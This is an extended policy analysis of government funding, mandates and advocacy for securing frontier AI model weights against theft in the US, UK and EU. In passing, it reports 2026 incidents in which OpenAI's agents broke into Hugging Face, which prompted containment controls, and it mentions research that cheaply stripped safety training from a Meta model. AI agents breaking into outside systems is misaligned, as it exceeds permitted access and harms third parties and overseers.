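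A mandatory framework could improve lab security, since the voluntary ones at Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all have sections on protecting weights. But requiring a framework would not in itself require developers to reach SL3 or SL4. A developer could comply with a promise as loose as Meta's, to do what is "commercially practicable", unless the regulator or the outside assessors insisted on more. Developers would pay for the security, but the government would need money to check it, which Congress would have to appropriate even if the bill authorised a sum.

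The incidents of 2026 have pushed the debate towards containment. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, called for new language on containing AI agents and for a committee vote in September. OpenAI also shifted its own spending towards containment after the break-in. A publicly confirmed theft of frontier weights might have a similar effect on Congress, but too late to protect the stolen model.

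### How small the public sums are

Congress hasn't publicly set aside any identifiable money specifically for protecting private developers' weights. A generous estimate could be CAISI's entire $10 million. The administration's 2027 request includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That is 4,600 times as much. It is only a request, and some of it might pay for secure facilities, but it gives an idea of the government's priorities for AI spending.

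There is a good argument against subsidising these companies. Anthropic, for example, has plenty of cash, and taxpayers have no obvious reason to buy its security. If Congress accepted this argument but took theft seriously, it would require strong security by law instead. That would cost the Treasury little, though members would lose the goodwill of some powerful companies and could be accused of slowing America down. Apart from section 1513, which applies only to the Pentagon's suppliers, Congress hasn't done this either. The lack of a legal requirement is therefore better evidence than the lack of a subsidy that Congress is willing to give up little for stronger lab security.

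Classified spending complicates this judgement. The intelligence committees authorise money for the NSA and other agencies in a bill whose detailed sums are secret, so the AI Security Center's budget could be larger than CAISI's. If the center had 100 staff costing $300,000 each (invented figures), it would spend $30 million a year, and total spending would be four times the public amount. Some of those staff might work only on helping developers keep spies out.

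Some kinds of spending are much easier to hide than others. A team of analysts, warnings to company security chiefs or a test of a developer's defences could all go unnoticed. A programme to build SL5 training sites for tens of billions of dollars would be much harder to hide, because it would need land, power and construction crews. Private companies can't obey a general legal duty unless it is public, although a classified contract can impose strict terms on a particular supplier. The lack of publicly disclosed funding is therefore weak evidence about whether the government gives developers discreet help, but fairly strong evidence that Congress hasn't funded the most expensive kinds of protection or imposed a general requirement for them.

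## Executive agencies and regulators: help, mandates and cuts

Executive agencies can do a lot to improve lab security without waiting for Congress. They can warn developers about spies, vet their staff, test their defences or build secure sites, all at taxpayers' expense. They can also require security measures and leave developers to pay for them. Cutting the staff who do this work saves public money but leaves developers with less help and fewer inspections. Since January 2025 the US government has withdrawn the strictest security duties it had planned, promised voluntary help, and lost about a third of the staff at its main civilian cybersecurity agency. The European Union now imposes the strongest general duty to protect model weights.

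### The rules of January 2025

In its last week in office, the Biden administration attached security conditions to AI companies' access to federal land and foreign markets. An executive order of 14 January 2025 offered federal sites for large AI data centres. Companies that accepted would have to follow government standards for protecting any model weights there and pay for construction.

The Commerce Department's export rule, issued the same week, covered advanced chips and, for the first time, model weights. Developers would need a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to most countries. Cloud companies that wanted general permission to build abroad would have to meet requirements on cybersecurity, physical security and staff. The security requirements would have done more to prevent theft than the licence, because spies would bypass the licensing process.

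The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was withdrawing the export rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect. Trump revoked the order on federal sites on 23 July. Developers probably spent very little complying with either. The Commerce Department objected that the export rule would burden companies and damage relations with friendly countries, so the withdrawal doesn't show that the administration opposed lab security. But the administration dropped the rule's security conditions along with its limits on chips, though it could have kept the conditions.

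### The Action Plan and the June 2026 orders

On the day he revoked the order, Trump published an AI Action Plan. Under the plan, agencies would work with developers to protect AI from hackers and disloyal staff, write standards for high-security data centres for military and intelligence use, and set up a centre for sharing information about threats. The work on standards has moved forward, with NIST's draft analysis and its workshop in July 2026. Trump ordered much the same direct help for developers again in June 2026, which suggests that the original promise had led to little in its first year.

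He signed two documents that month. The first was an executive order on 2 June. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The stated policy in the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), includes protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but none of its instructions requires developers to guard their weights or agencies to help them. Agencies must defend federal computers, coordinate the repair of software flaws and build a classified test of how well AI models can hack. Developers of the models that do best on the test may give the government access up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. R&D World (2026) notes that the window had been 90 days.

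That review could cost developers more than anything else in the order. If a new model would earn $100 million a week, as in an earlier example, a 30-day wait would postpone about $430 million of sales. The wait might cost nothing if the company would have spent those weeks on its own tests. The review measures what the model can do to other people's computers and doesn't protect the model from theft. It also gives more people access to an unreleased model, though the order requires safeguards for that access against hackers and insiders.

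The second document, a national security memorandum signed on 5 June, deals with theft directly. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) gives several agencies, including the NSA and the Energy Department, 120 days to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to secure the most advanced AI. It suggests that the agencies could:

- share intelligence about threats and stage joint mock attacks
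- help to vet staff
- support security research that companies can't do alone
- improve the physical and digital security of data centres
- give developers the sort of technical support that defence contractors get

This is the most useful offer of help the US government has made to developers. Vetting 5,000 employees at $6,000 each (invented figures) would cost the government $30 million, three times the maximum Congress allowed for CAISI's work in 2026. But the memorandum says only that partnerships "may" include these things, and, like the order, it depends on Congress appropriating the money.

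The 120-day deadline passed on 3 October, and by early December there was no public sign that the agencies had formed the partnerships. They may have done so quietly, since the memorandum provided for a classified annex and a developer that gets help against spies has reason not to publicise it.

Trump also asked for a plan within 90 days to give the security agencies enough computing power, including AI facilities with "appropriate high security requirements". These facilities would serve the government's own users, but if Congress pays for them, they could give some experience to the engineers who work on Nevo's proposed secure sites.

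### Help that developers have received

Most of the government's visible help concerns distillation, which doesn't require stealing weights. In April 2026 the White House accused groups, mainly Chinese ones, of using tens of thousands of fake accounts to extract the abilities of American models. According to InfoCom's Greek-language *Η Ουάσιγκτον κατηγορεί την Κίνα για εκστρατείες κλοπής τεχνολογίας* (2026), the White House promised to tell AI companies what it knew about these groups' tactics and to help them coordinate their defences.

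The NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend civilian government networks and private infrastructure, followed with a detailed public warning on 8 September. MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models* reports that the agencies named six Chinese companies and judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the warning also describes the grey-market resellers that hide where requests come from, and signs of distillation that a developer can look for, such as an account with far more usage than its subscription would suggest.

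Developers get the information for free but pay to act on it. One recommendation is to subtly alter the answers sent to suspected distillers, which could also spoil the service for honest customers mistaken for them. Suppose 1,000 of a developer's million accounts belong to distillers. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the distillers and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of everyone else would flag 900 distillers and about 5,000 honest customers. A company might reasonably decide that altering answers is too expensive, and the government hasn't offered to share the loss.

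CAISI has worked more closely with developers. NIST, its parent agency, has agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that give it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that these agreements didn't require public reports and left out some frontier companies. In 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session, and that OpenAI had fixed them within a business day. This work was publicly funded, but it protected OpenAI's customers. There is no public account of CAISI testing whether an intruder could copy a developer's weights.

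In 2024 the NSA's AI Security Center and partner agencies published guidance on deploying AI systems securely. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the standards that informed the security frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so at least one developer seems to have used it. The NSA's newer role is to decide which models are powerful enough for the voluntary review. Its deputy director wouldn't say which companies were taking part, according to DiMolfetta.

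The rules of that review are secret too. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalised them in August but did not publish them. They were still unpublished when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions*, which calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. If he is right, the government already has some leverage over developers and could use it to ask for better protection of weights, but outsiders can't tell whether it has done so. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends the secrecy, arguing that the review is mostly meant to give the government a head start on new hacking abilities. That is a fair reason to hide test results, but a much weaker one for hiding what developers must do.

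The Justice Department also protects labs by prosecuting thieves. On 5 November it announced a task force to coordinate its AI cases, with members from the FBI and the department's National Security Division. According to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, one of its purposes is to protect American AI from misuse by foreign states and criminals. Prosecution can deter an engineer who lives in California, but it does little to deter a hacker who works for a foreign intelligence service and stays abroad. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, objects that this approach catches spies only after they have got in, and cites the federal prosecution of Linwei Ding for stealing Google's secrets as one example.

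### British funding

Britain has spent more than the United States on a comparable body. In 2023 it put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, whose budget has since been about £66 million a year, several times CAISI's. Most of this money pays for testing what models can do and whether their safeguards hold, so counting all of it as lab security would be misleading, as it would be for CAISI's budget. Britain also has less to protect at home, because the leading developers train most of their models elsewhere.

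The UK AI Security Institute's value to developers depends partly on getting models early, and the White House wants American officials to see them first. According to Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the reason is that the developers are American companies. Letting fewer governments see an unreleased model might reduce the risk of a leak, but the White House didn't give that as a reason.

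### Cuts at CISA

CISA's staff fell by about a third in 2025, from roughly 3,400 people to 2,400, as employees took buyouts, resigned or lost their jobs. If each departing employee had cost $200,000 a year (an invented figure), the government saved $200 million a year, or 20 times what Congress allowed for CAISI.

Nobody has publicly tied these cuts to a security failure at an AI developer. Few of the people who left had probably worked on AI labs, and a company like Google has more security engineers than CISA could lend it. The cuts matter more because CISA could have become a source of security help for AI developers. It already runs free scans for security flaws, warns companies about attacks and stages mock break-ins, roughly the services that Trump's memorandum offers to AI developers. In 2025 it ended contracts for some of the specialists who carried out the mock break-ins, though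 it said its own team was still at work.

The June order also added to CISA's work by requiring it to issue new directives for defending federal networks, help build the clearinghouse for software flaws, and find ways to get security tools to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. With a third fewer people, CISA would have to take staff from that work to help AI companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and its leaders could easily justify helping the hospitals first.

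### The White House accord of 29 September

After the summer's break-ins by AI agents, Trump signed a voluntary agreement with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX on 29 September. He has called it "morally binding". The companies promised to set up internal teams to monitor what their AI can do, work with independent auditors and form an independent committee to oversee this work, according to iDNES.cz's Czech-language *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

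At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to set up the teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year, and to aim for the committees to meet by 31 January 2027. The costs are small. A team of 20 people at $400,000 each and a $5 million audit (all invented figures) would cost a company $13 million a year.

More importantly, the controls are meant to contain models rather than protect their weights from theft. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor who checks this thoroughly might notice that an engineer could steal the weights, but the public terms don't require auditors to look for that.

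Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, oversees the accord. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that one of its leaders will build a system for developers to warn the government about breaches and hacks. This could help against theft, because officials who see every developer's reports might recognise a campaign where each company had seen only an isolated attempt. The force told companies that it wouldn't tolerate late reports, but its first meeting didn't discuss any new laws or rules, so it isn't clear what the penalty would be.

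Clayton may also let the industry set up a body to write its own safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. A developer could then improve its security without fearing that its rivals would save money by doing less. The companies would also have an incentive to set standards that all of them already meet.

### Legal duties in Europe, California and New York

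The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. According to the explanatory text, this includes protection against theft. The Act doesn't define "adequate", so developers rely on a code of practice, which they can sign to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and xAI signed the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, but the Act still applies to it.

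A developer that signs must choose a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it will defend against, including at least non-state outsiders and insiders. xAI's framework probably took the term from the code. The developer must then take measures to meet the goal. For unreleased weights, it keeps a register of every device and place that holds them, encrypts them in storage and in transit, limits physical access, checks the backgrounds of staff who can reach them and brings in outsiders to review its defences. It may use other measures if they work as well.

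These requirements are serious, and most resemble RAND's SL3. An earlier draft named SL3 as the minimum, but the final version doesn't set a level. It also doesn't clearly require a defence against states, because a developer includes one only if it expects states to attack.

| | EU AI Act and code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty on weights | Set a security goal and meet it | Publish a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights, and follow it | Close to California's |
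| Minimum RAND level | None | None | None |
| Time to report a serious incident | 5 days for theft of weights | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Enforceable from | August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

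Only the European fine is large enough to change a big developer's calculations. For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, a 3 per cent fine would be $1.5 billion, while California's maximum for one violation is $1 million. The California fine alone would give a board little reason to approve a $200 million security programme. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and sent out information requests the same month. Companies need lawyers and engineers to answer these requests, but they face a larger cost if the Commission later decides that their protection is inadequate.

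Under the reporting rules in California's law, unauthorised access to model weights, or theft of them, counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign state copied a model and quietly used it for research, the developer wouldn't have to tell California under that rule. The European code calls for a report within days, whether or not anyone was hurt.

The state laws mostly hold developers to their own promises, which gives developers a reason to keep those promises vague. California and New York took this approach partly because legislators didn't want to set technical standards that would soon be out of date. But they could have required independent tests of developers' defences without prescribing what the defences should be.

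### How other dangerous industries paid for security

American regulators have faced this problem before, in industries where one company's poor security can hurt many other people. Mitch and colleagues, writing for RAND, studied how the government and industry groups enforce security standards in nuclear power, chemicals, health care, electricity, payment cards and government contracting. They found that the bodies that created these standards did so because they thought companies wouldn't protect themselves well enough on their own.

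The reasons differed by industry. A release of radiation or theft of dangerous chemicals would mostly harm people outside the company, and more than 89 million people in the United States live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical site. Shareholders would bear only a fraction of the damage, so they had too little reason to pay to prevent it. In health care, regulators wanted to protect patients' records as they moved from paper to computers. Patients suffer when a hospital loses their records, and they can't easily check a hospital's servers before choosing it. In electricity, one careless utility could bring down a grid it shared with other utilities.

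Frontier AI has something in common with all of these. Most of the harm from stolen weights could fall on outsiders, customers can't inspect a developer's defences, and a thief can target whichever developer of similar models has the weakest security. The comparison is weakest on evidence, because regulators of electricity and health care were reacting to blackouts and stolen records, whereas no one has publicly confirmed a theft of frontier weights. Mitch and colleagues accept that the case for strict rules depends on how dangerous policymakers expect AI to become.

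Companies in these industries paid for most of their own protection, but the public paid for some of it:

- Nuclear operators pay for their guards and barriers, and also for most of the regulator's budget, through fees. However, a long-standing federal rule says they needn't design their plants to withstand an attack by a foreign enemy of the United States.
- Chemical companies chose their own ways to meet 18 security standards and paid for them, while the government paid for the inspectors.
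- Hospitals and doctors paid to protect patients' records. From 2009 Congress also provided billions of dollars to help them move to electronic records, and they had to assess their security risks to get the money.

The nuclear arrangement would be a good starting point for AI. Developers would pay for protection against criminals and insiders, roughly SL3, because any company holding something so valuable should be able to provide that protection itself. The government would pay for part of the protection against foreign intelligence agencies, since defending companies against states is its job. Arnold similarly calls for treating security spending as a "strategic co-investment" and for federal partnerships to support the leading labs.

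AI labs differ from nuclear plants in one way that makes them more expensive for the public to protect. A foreign attack on a nuclear plant would be an act of war, and the threat of retaliation discourages it even without federal guards at the gate. A state that copies a model's weights may never be found out, so retaliation is a much weaker deterrent, and the government would have to help with defences inside the company.

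Mitch and colleagues describe four ways to apply these lessons to AI and rate each by the security it would achieve and the burden on companies. The examples in the last column aren't theirs.

| Approach | Expected security | Burden on companies | Closest example in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | High | High | The EU AI Act, though it sets no fixed level |
| Approval for companies that sell to the government | Medium | Medium | The Pentagon's planned rules for AI suppliers |
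| Certification by an industry body | Medium-low | Low | The body that Clayton may allow |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | The partnerships in Trump's June memorandum |

The executive branch has put most of its effort into the last two approaches, which cost developers the least and which Mitch and colleagues expect to protect the least. The ratings are judgements based on case studies and interviews, and the researchers couldn't get enough data to say which of the older regimes produced the best security.

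### Whether mandates only produce paperwork

Opponents of mandates say that companies will learn to focus on passing audits instead of stopping attacks. They also argue that security engineers would spend their time documenting controls, that small developers would struggle to afford the lawyers, and that Chinese developers might not face similar rules.

There is plenty of evidence for this from the older regimes. Mitch and colleagues report that some scanning tools used to certify payment-card security missed known flaws in independent tests, so companies got certificates while their systems remained vulnerable. The government hadn't updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical sites in more than a decade, and some companies found that it no longer applied to them. In 2024 the health department's inspector general found that audits of patient-data security were too narrow to judge how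 well the data was protected.

Much of the trouble came from governments setting rules without paying to enforce them. The number of investigators for patient data fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023, to 60 at one point, while breaches rose sharply. The law behind the chemical programme expired in 2023, so CISA can no longer enforce the programme. Judging by these cases, a mandate on AI developers that relied on a shrinking agency for enforcement would probably produce good documents but uneven security.

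Voluntary standards had problems too. The electricity industry wrote its own after a blackout in 1965 cut off 30 million people, but some utilities didn't fully comply. The industry's standards body asked for legal powers, and in 2005, two years after the largest blackout on the grid, Congress let it penalise companies that broke the rules. This request is better evidence that a mandate was needed than a regulator's opinion would be, because it came from an industry that had tried self-regulation for decades.

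The best way to avoid a paper exercise is to test whether the defences work. Mitch and colleagues include inspections and government-run mock attacks in their strictest model. For example, a regulator could place a dummy file the size of a frontier model in a developer's weight store and give a team of ten hackers four weeks to get it out. At $400,000 a year per hacker, one attempt would cost about $310,000, and testing five developers twice a year would cost $3.1 million. That is less than a third of CAISI's $10 million. (The team size and the salary are invented, and the government would struggle to recruit people this skilled.)

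A developer couldn't pass such a test by writing a better policy. It could pass and still be vulnerable to a state that spent two years placing an employee inside the company, because no four-week exercise would reproduce that. But a developer that failed would learn of a problem that it couldn't have found by auditing its documents, and the regulator could order it to fix the problem at its own expense.

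## What China hawks and safety advocates asked for, set against what each backed

By the summer of 2024, some China hawks and some safety advocates had publicly called for AI labs that could withstand attacks by the most capable states, roughly SL5 on RAND's scale. Neither group could order a developer to comply, but hawks in Congress could write bills and use their influence to pass them, and safety advocates had donors, skilled recruits and contacts inside the companies. How each group used these means shows how much it wanted lab security compared with its other goals.

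### What the hawks asked for

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the most detailed demand in June 2024, a year after his memo at OpenAI. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he called for data centres with no outside connections and with physical security like a military base's, both for training models and for serving them. Researchers would work under constant monitoring in rooms built for state secrets. He thought developers could protect themselves against ordinary industrial espionage by copying the practices of secretive trading firms. Citing an unnamed security expert, he wrote that they would need something close to a government project to stop an all-out Chinese effort.

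He worried even more about research secrets than about weights. He conceded that GPT-4's weights wouldn't help China much, but predicted that American labs would leak the main breakthroughs behind human-level AI within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, but because the theft of ideas leaves even fewer traces than the theft of files, nobody can check the prediction from public evidence.

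The House select committee on China asked for less. In April 2025 it recommended that a federal agency write physical and cyber security standards to protect frontier developers against theft and distillation, but it didn't specify a security level. Its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, also published *The US Must Win the AI Race*, a framework under which developers would train all frontier models in the United States and overseas AI data centres would have to meet strict security standards.

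In August 2025 Arnold proposed rules that would depend on how dangerous a model is. The government would leave low-risk models alone. For high-risk ones it would audit the data centres, vet and clear the staff, and treat the models and the methods for building them as state secrets. He proposed this despite having written at length about the harm that government secrecy does. He also backed the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which would have asked the NSA only for a playbook.

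*China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, calls for federal security standards across the frontier AI industry. It argues that theft by China mostly harms the United States as a whole and that developers have little reason to pay to prevent it. It describes the Pentagon's planned framework for AI suppliers as a valuable first step, but objects that the framework has no required timetable and covers only direct military contractors.

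### What the safety advocates asked for

Jeffrey Ladish made a similar demand about four months before Aschenbrenner. He had worked on security at Anthropic and now runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, he said developers needed SL5. He guessed that most were between SL2 and SL3, and that SL5 would take about a third of a company's total budget. Anthropic spent more than $7.3 billion on computing alone in the first half of 2026, so a third of its budget for those six months would have been at least $2.4 billion. No developer has disclosed security spending close to that.

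Ladish wanted a partnership between companies and the government. He argued that companies employ most of the best defenders, but that only the government has hackers good enough to test whether a defence would stop an attack by a top state. He was also quite worried about a government gaining sole control of such a powerful technology.

In *Implications of the AI Security Gap* (2025), a researcher at Apollo Research, writing in a personal capacity, said that under SL5 safety researchers would have to wait for approval before running experiments and would have fewer colleagues to discuss them with. Work on what happens inside a model would suffer especially, because the results might contain too much information about the weights to leave the secure network. The researcher nonetheless called this "a minimal price to pay".

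Several of these people belong to both camps. Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of one or two years over China would leave time to make very advanced AI safe, but one or two months would not. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists about how the United States could run and secure a national AI project. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) called for binding standards to protect model weights and tighter controls on chip exports.

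### The hawks' votes went to chips

The China committee's main statement of what it wanted in 2026 was *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, published on 16 April. Seven of its eight recommendations concern chips, cloud access to chips, chipmaking tools, or penalties for breaking export controls. The other concerns distillation and includes a request that Congress fund a centre where AI companies and the government could share information about threats. The committee cited Linwei Ding's theft of Google's secrets as a reason for harsher penalties, but it didn't ask Congress to make labs protect their secrets better.

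Six days later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a package of export-control bills that included the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Moolenaar was an original cosponsor. In a statement the next day, he promised to keep working on export controls and on limiting China's use of distillation to get American technology. He and the chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee also investigated American companies that use Chinese models. They had written to Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes a popular coding tool, according to the committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026).

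The committee took a political risk over chips. In January 2026 the Trump administration had started considering licences to sell China Nvidia's H200, a powerful previous-generation chip. The committee responded by backing bills to limit such sales, which put its Republican members at odds with a president of their own party and with Nvidia, the world's leading AI chip company. Members who care about lab security, such as Banks and Harrigan, have written letters and proposed amendments, but none seems to have taken a comparable risk over lab security.

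There are good reasons to put chip controls ahead of lab security. The Commerce Department can already legally restrict exports, while no American agency has general authority over how a lab guards its weights. Chip controls also make theft less rewarding, because a thief needs chips to run a stolen model. Mahmood cites an estimate that all Chinese organisations together own a fifth as much AI computing power as Google.

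Aschenbrenner disagreed with this ranking. He estimated that chip controls make computing perhaps three times as expensive for Chinese labs, while American research secrets could be worth 10 to 100 times as much computing. His reasoning treats a developer's strength as a product:

effective computing = chips × efficiency of methods

Suppose an American developer has 10 times as many chips as its Chinese rival (an invented figure) and methods 10 times as efficient, the low end of his range. Its lead is then a factor of 100. If the rival steals the methods, the lead falls to 10. If instead chip controls end and the rival can buy three times as many chips, the lead falls to 33. This comparison depends on how much better the American methods are. If they are only twice as efficient, the lead starts at 20. Stealing the methods then cuts it to 10, but ending chip controls cuts it to about 7, so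 the chip controls matter more.

Former officials argued for spending more to protect labs at a House Intelligence Committee hearing in July 2026. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that H.R. McMaster, Trump's former national security adviser, thought counterintelligence had fallen far behind the threat. The White House had told the FBI and the intelligence agencies to protect American quantum computing research from spies, but hadn't set up an equivalent programme for AI. Even at this hearing, Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, criticised the administration for relaxing chip controls.

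### The advocates' money, careers and pressure

Safety advocates had more direct ways to improve lab security and used some of them. Donors paid for much of the early work on security levels and SL5. Other advocates changed careers. According to Ladish, Anthropic's security team grew from two part-time members in 2022, including him, to a few dozen people by early 2024, and planned to double. He also described growing interest in security at 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, and a security event that drew about 100 people. Anthropic would have needed a bigger security team anyway as it grew, but someone had to persuade people to apply, and Ladish worked on that.

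Advocates also pressured developers. In 2025, Habryka and other critics examined the wording of Anthropic's security promises and got senior staff to answer them in public. Such criticism takes few resources, but it makes a vague promise harder to present as a strong one.

Even so, lab security seems to have ranked below testing models and making them behave well. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute give it little or no separate attention in their ratings. Amodei wrote that many safety advocates, including Anthropic, had so far concentrated on transparency laws, chip controls and data about jobs, because going further had seemed impossible. Three of the five parts of his own proposal for regulating frontier models deal with testing models and blocking dangerous ones, and weight security is part of a fourth. These are rough measures, since nobody has published a breakdown of what advocates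 spend on each cause.

An advocate could defend this order on the grounds that good security won't help much if the developer's own model is dangerous. But Ladish points out that a thief would probably be less careful with a model than its developer was, so theft could undo years of alignment work. His group showed how easily safety training can be undone by removing it from a Meta model for a few hundred dollars.

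### Whether the agreement is cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. A sceptic could call the whole agreement between China hawks and safety advocates on lab security cheap talk, since strong protection would slow research or cost the public money and neither camp has accepted that. The table shows what each person or group asked for and which drawbacks they openly accepted.

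| Voice | Date | Security requested | Cost accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladish | February 2024 | SL5 | About a third of a developer's budget |
| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | Protection from any state, roughly SL5 | Research 10 per cent slower |
| *Implications of the AI Security Gap* | 2025 | SL5 | Much slower safety research |
| House China committee | April 2025 | Federal standards, no level | None stated |
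| Arnold | August 2025 | "Military-grade" for high-risk models | Public co-investment, no sum |
| Amodei | June 2026 | "Strong" standards, no level | None stated then; a delayed training run in November |

Some people have said they accept the sacrifices that stronger security requires, contrary to the sceptic's claim that nobody does. But most of those who named a large sacrifice wouldn't have had to make it themselves. Aschenbrenner no longer worked at a lab when he recommended slowing research by 10 per cent. The Apollo researcher had more to lose, because the slowdown would affect the researcher's own field.

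Aschenbrenner's argument for the 10 per cent is that keeping a national edge at 90 per cent of full speed is better than losing all of it to thieves. That assumes everything leaks without the security and nothing leaks with it. More generally, security is worth a 10 per cent slowdown if

0.9 × (1 − share leaked with security) > 1 − share leaked without it

If the measures stop all leaks, they are worthwhile when more than 10 per cent of progress would otherwise leak. If they only halve the leaks, the threshold rises to about 18 per cent. Both thresholds are low enough that his case for security could hold even if he greatly overestimates the scale of Chinese espionage.

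The 10 per cent may be too low. Mahmood cites an estimate that about 38 per cent of top AI researchers at American companies took their first degrees in China, and he treats unvetted foreign staff as a tremendous insider threat. Strict clearance rules would probably exclude many of these researchers, though a Chinese degree isn't evidence of disloyalty. If the rules excluded a quarter of them, American developers would lose nearly a tenth of their top researchers, in addition to any slowdown from other security measures. Hawks who want military-style vetting should say whether they would accept that loss.

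Some people have made personal sacrifices for lab security. Mahmood notes that Aschenbrenner's dismissal from OpenAI has been linked to his warnings about security, though the company denied that they were the reason. Engineers who moved into security gave up other work, and Amodei delayed a training run partly to protect weights. The charge of calling for security without backing it best fits the elected China hawks, who had the power to propose a binding security duty on every frontier lab but mostly used their influence on exports.

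### Whether the talk led to the spending

Advocates of lab security had called for the spending for two years before it came in 2026, but the timing doesn't show that they caused it. Developers could have ignored them until the break-ins of July 2026.

OpenAI's record supports the second explanation. Its leaders had heard warnings from staff since 2022 and from Aschenbrenner since 2023, yet the company made its most visible sacrifices within weeks of its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's delayed training run is better evidence of influence. The company gave theft as a reason for the delay, although its known failures that summer involved containment, and nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of its weights. But Amodei has warned about theft himself, so outside advocates may not have needed to persuade him. Anthropic also had a commercial motive to prevent theft, because its models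 were earning more than a billion dollars a week.

The clearest influence came from technical work. Anthropic consulted RAND's researchers when it wrote its first security standard in 2023, well before any of these incidents. Thiergart and her colleagues ran the SL5 Task Force quietly and included people from the industry. A developer that has just had a break-in wants a solution quickly and is likely to choose measures somebody has already designed, so advocates' earlier work may shape what a company buys even if an incident determines when it spends.

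Several kinds of evidence could separate influence from reaction:

- Security's share of each developer's budget before July 2026. The share matters because total spending would have risen with the company anyway.
- Orders for shielded buildings or more secure chips placed in 2024 or 2025, since these take years to deliver.
- Purchases that help against spies but not against straying agents, such as background checks and compartmentalised research.
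- Spending in 2027 and 2028, if no new incidents occur.

Suppose, using invented figures, that security's share of a developer's budget was 60 per cent likely to rise before July 2026 if advocates had persuaded the developer, and 20 per cent likely if it was responding only to incidents. Someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should be 75 per cent confident that advocates had influence after finding such a rise. A single internal memo citing RAND's study as the reason for a purchase might settle the question sooner.

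### The case against spending more

Some doubters think stolen weights lose their value too quickly to justify the expense of SL5. Mahmood puts the American lead at about seven months. A thief who copies a new model and gets it running within two months of its completion therefore gains five months, while one who takes six months gains only one. On this view, a developer should buy cheap measures that delay a thief, such as egress limits, and skip SL5.

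This argument is good on catching up but weaker on misuse, because a model that can help make a biological weapon will still be able to do so two years later. The argument also fails if a stolen model can do AI research by itself. Aschenbrenner fears most that China will steal such a model just as AI progress speeds up, because China could then use the copy to build better models, and its advantage would grow with time instead of shrinking.

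Doubters also point to distillation. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) explains that Chinese developers can buy records of conversations between American models and legitimate users of other companies' services. A developer can't stop this by closing suspicious accounts or guarding its weights. Chinese companies also publish the weights of capable models, so a criminal can download one for free.

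But outsiders can't distil a model that a company hasn't released. The more a developer keeps its best models for internal research, the more a rival needs to steal the weights or the methods. Free Chinese models reduce the value of guarding old American ones, but they lag months behind the frontier, and software companies can use that time to fix flaws that only the newest models can find.

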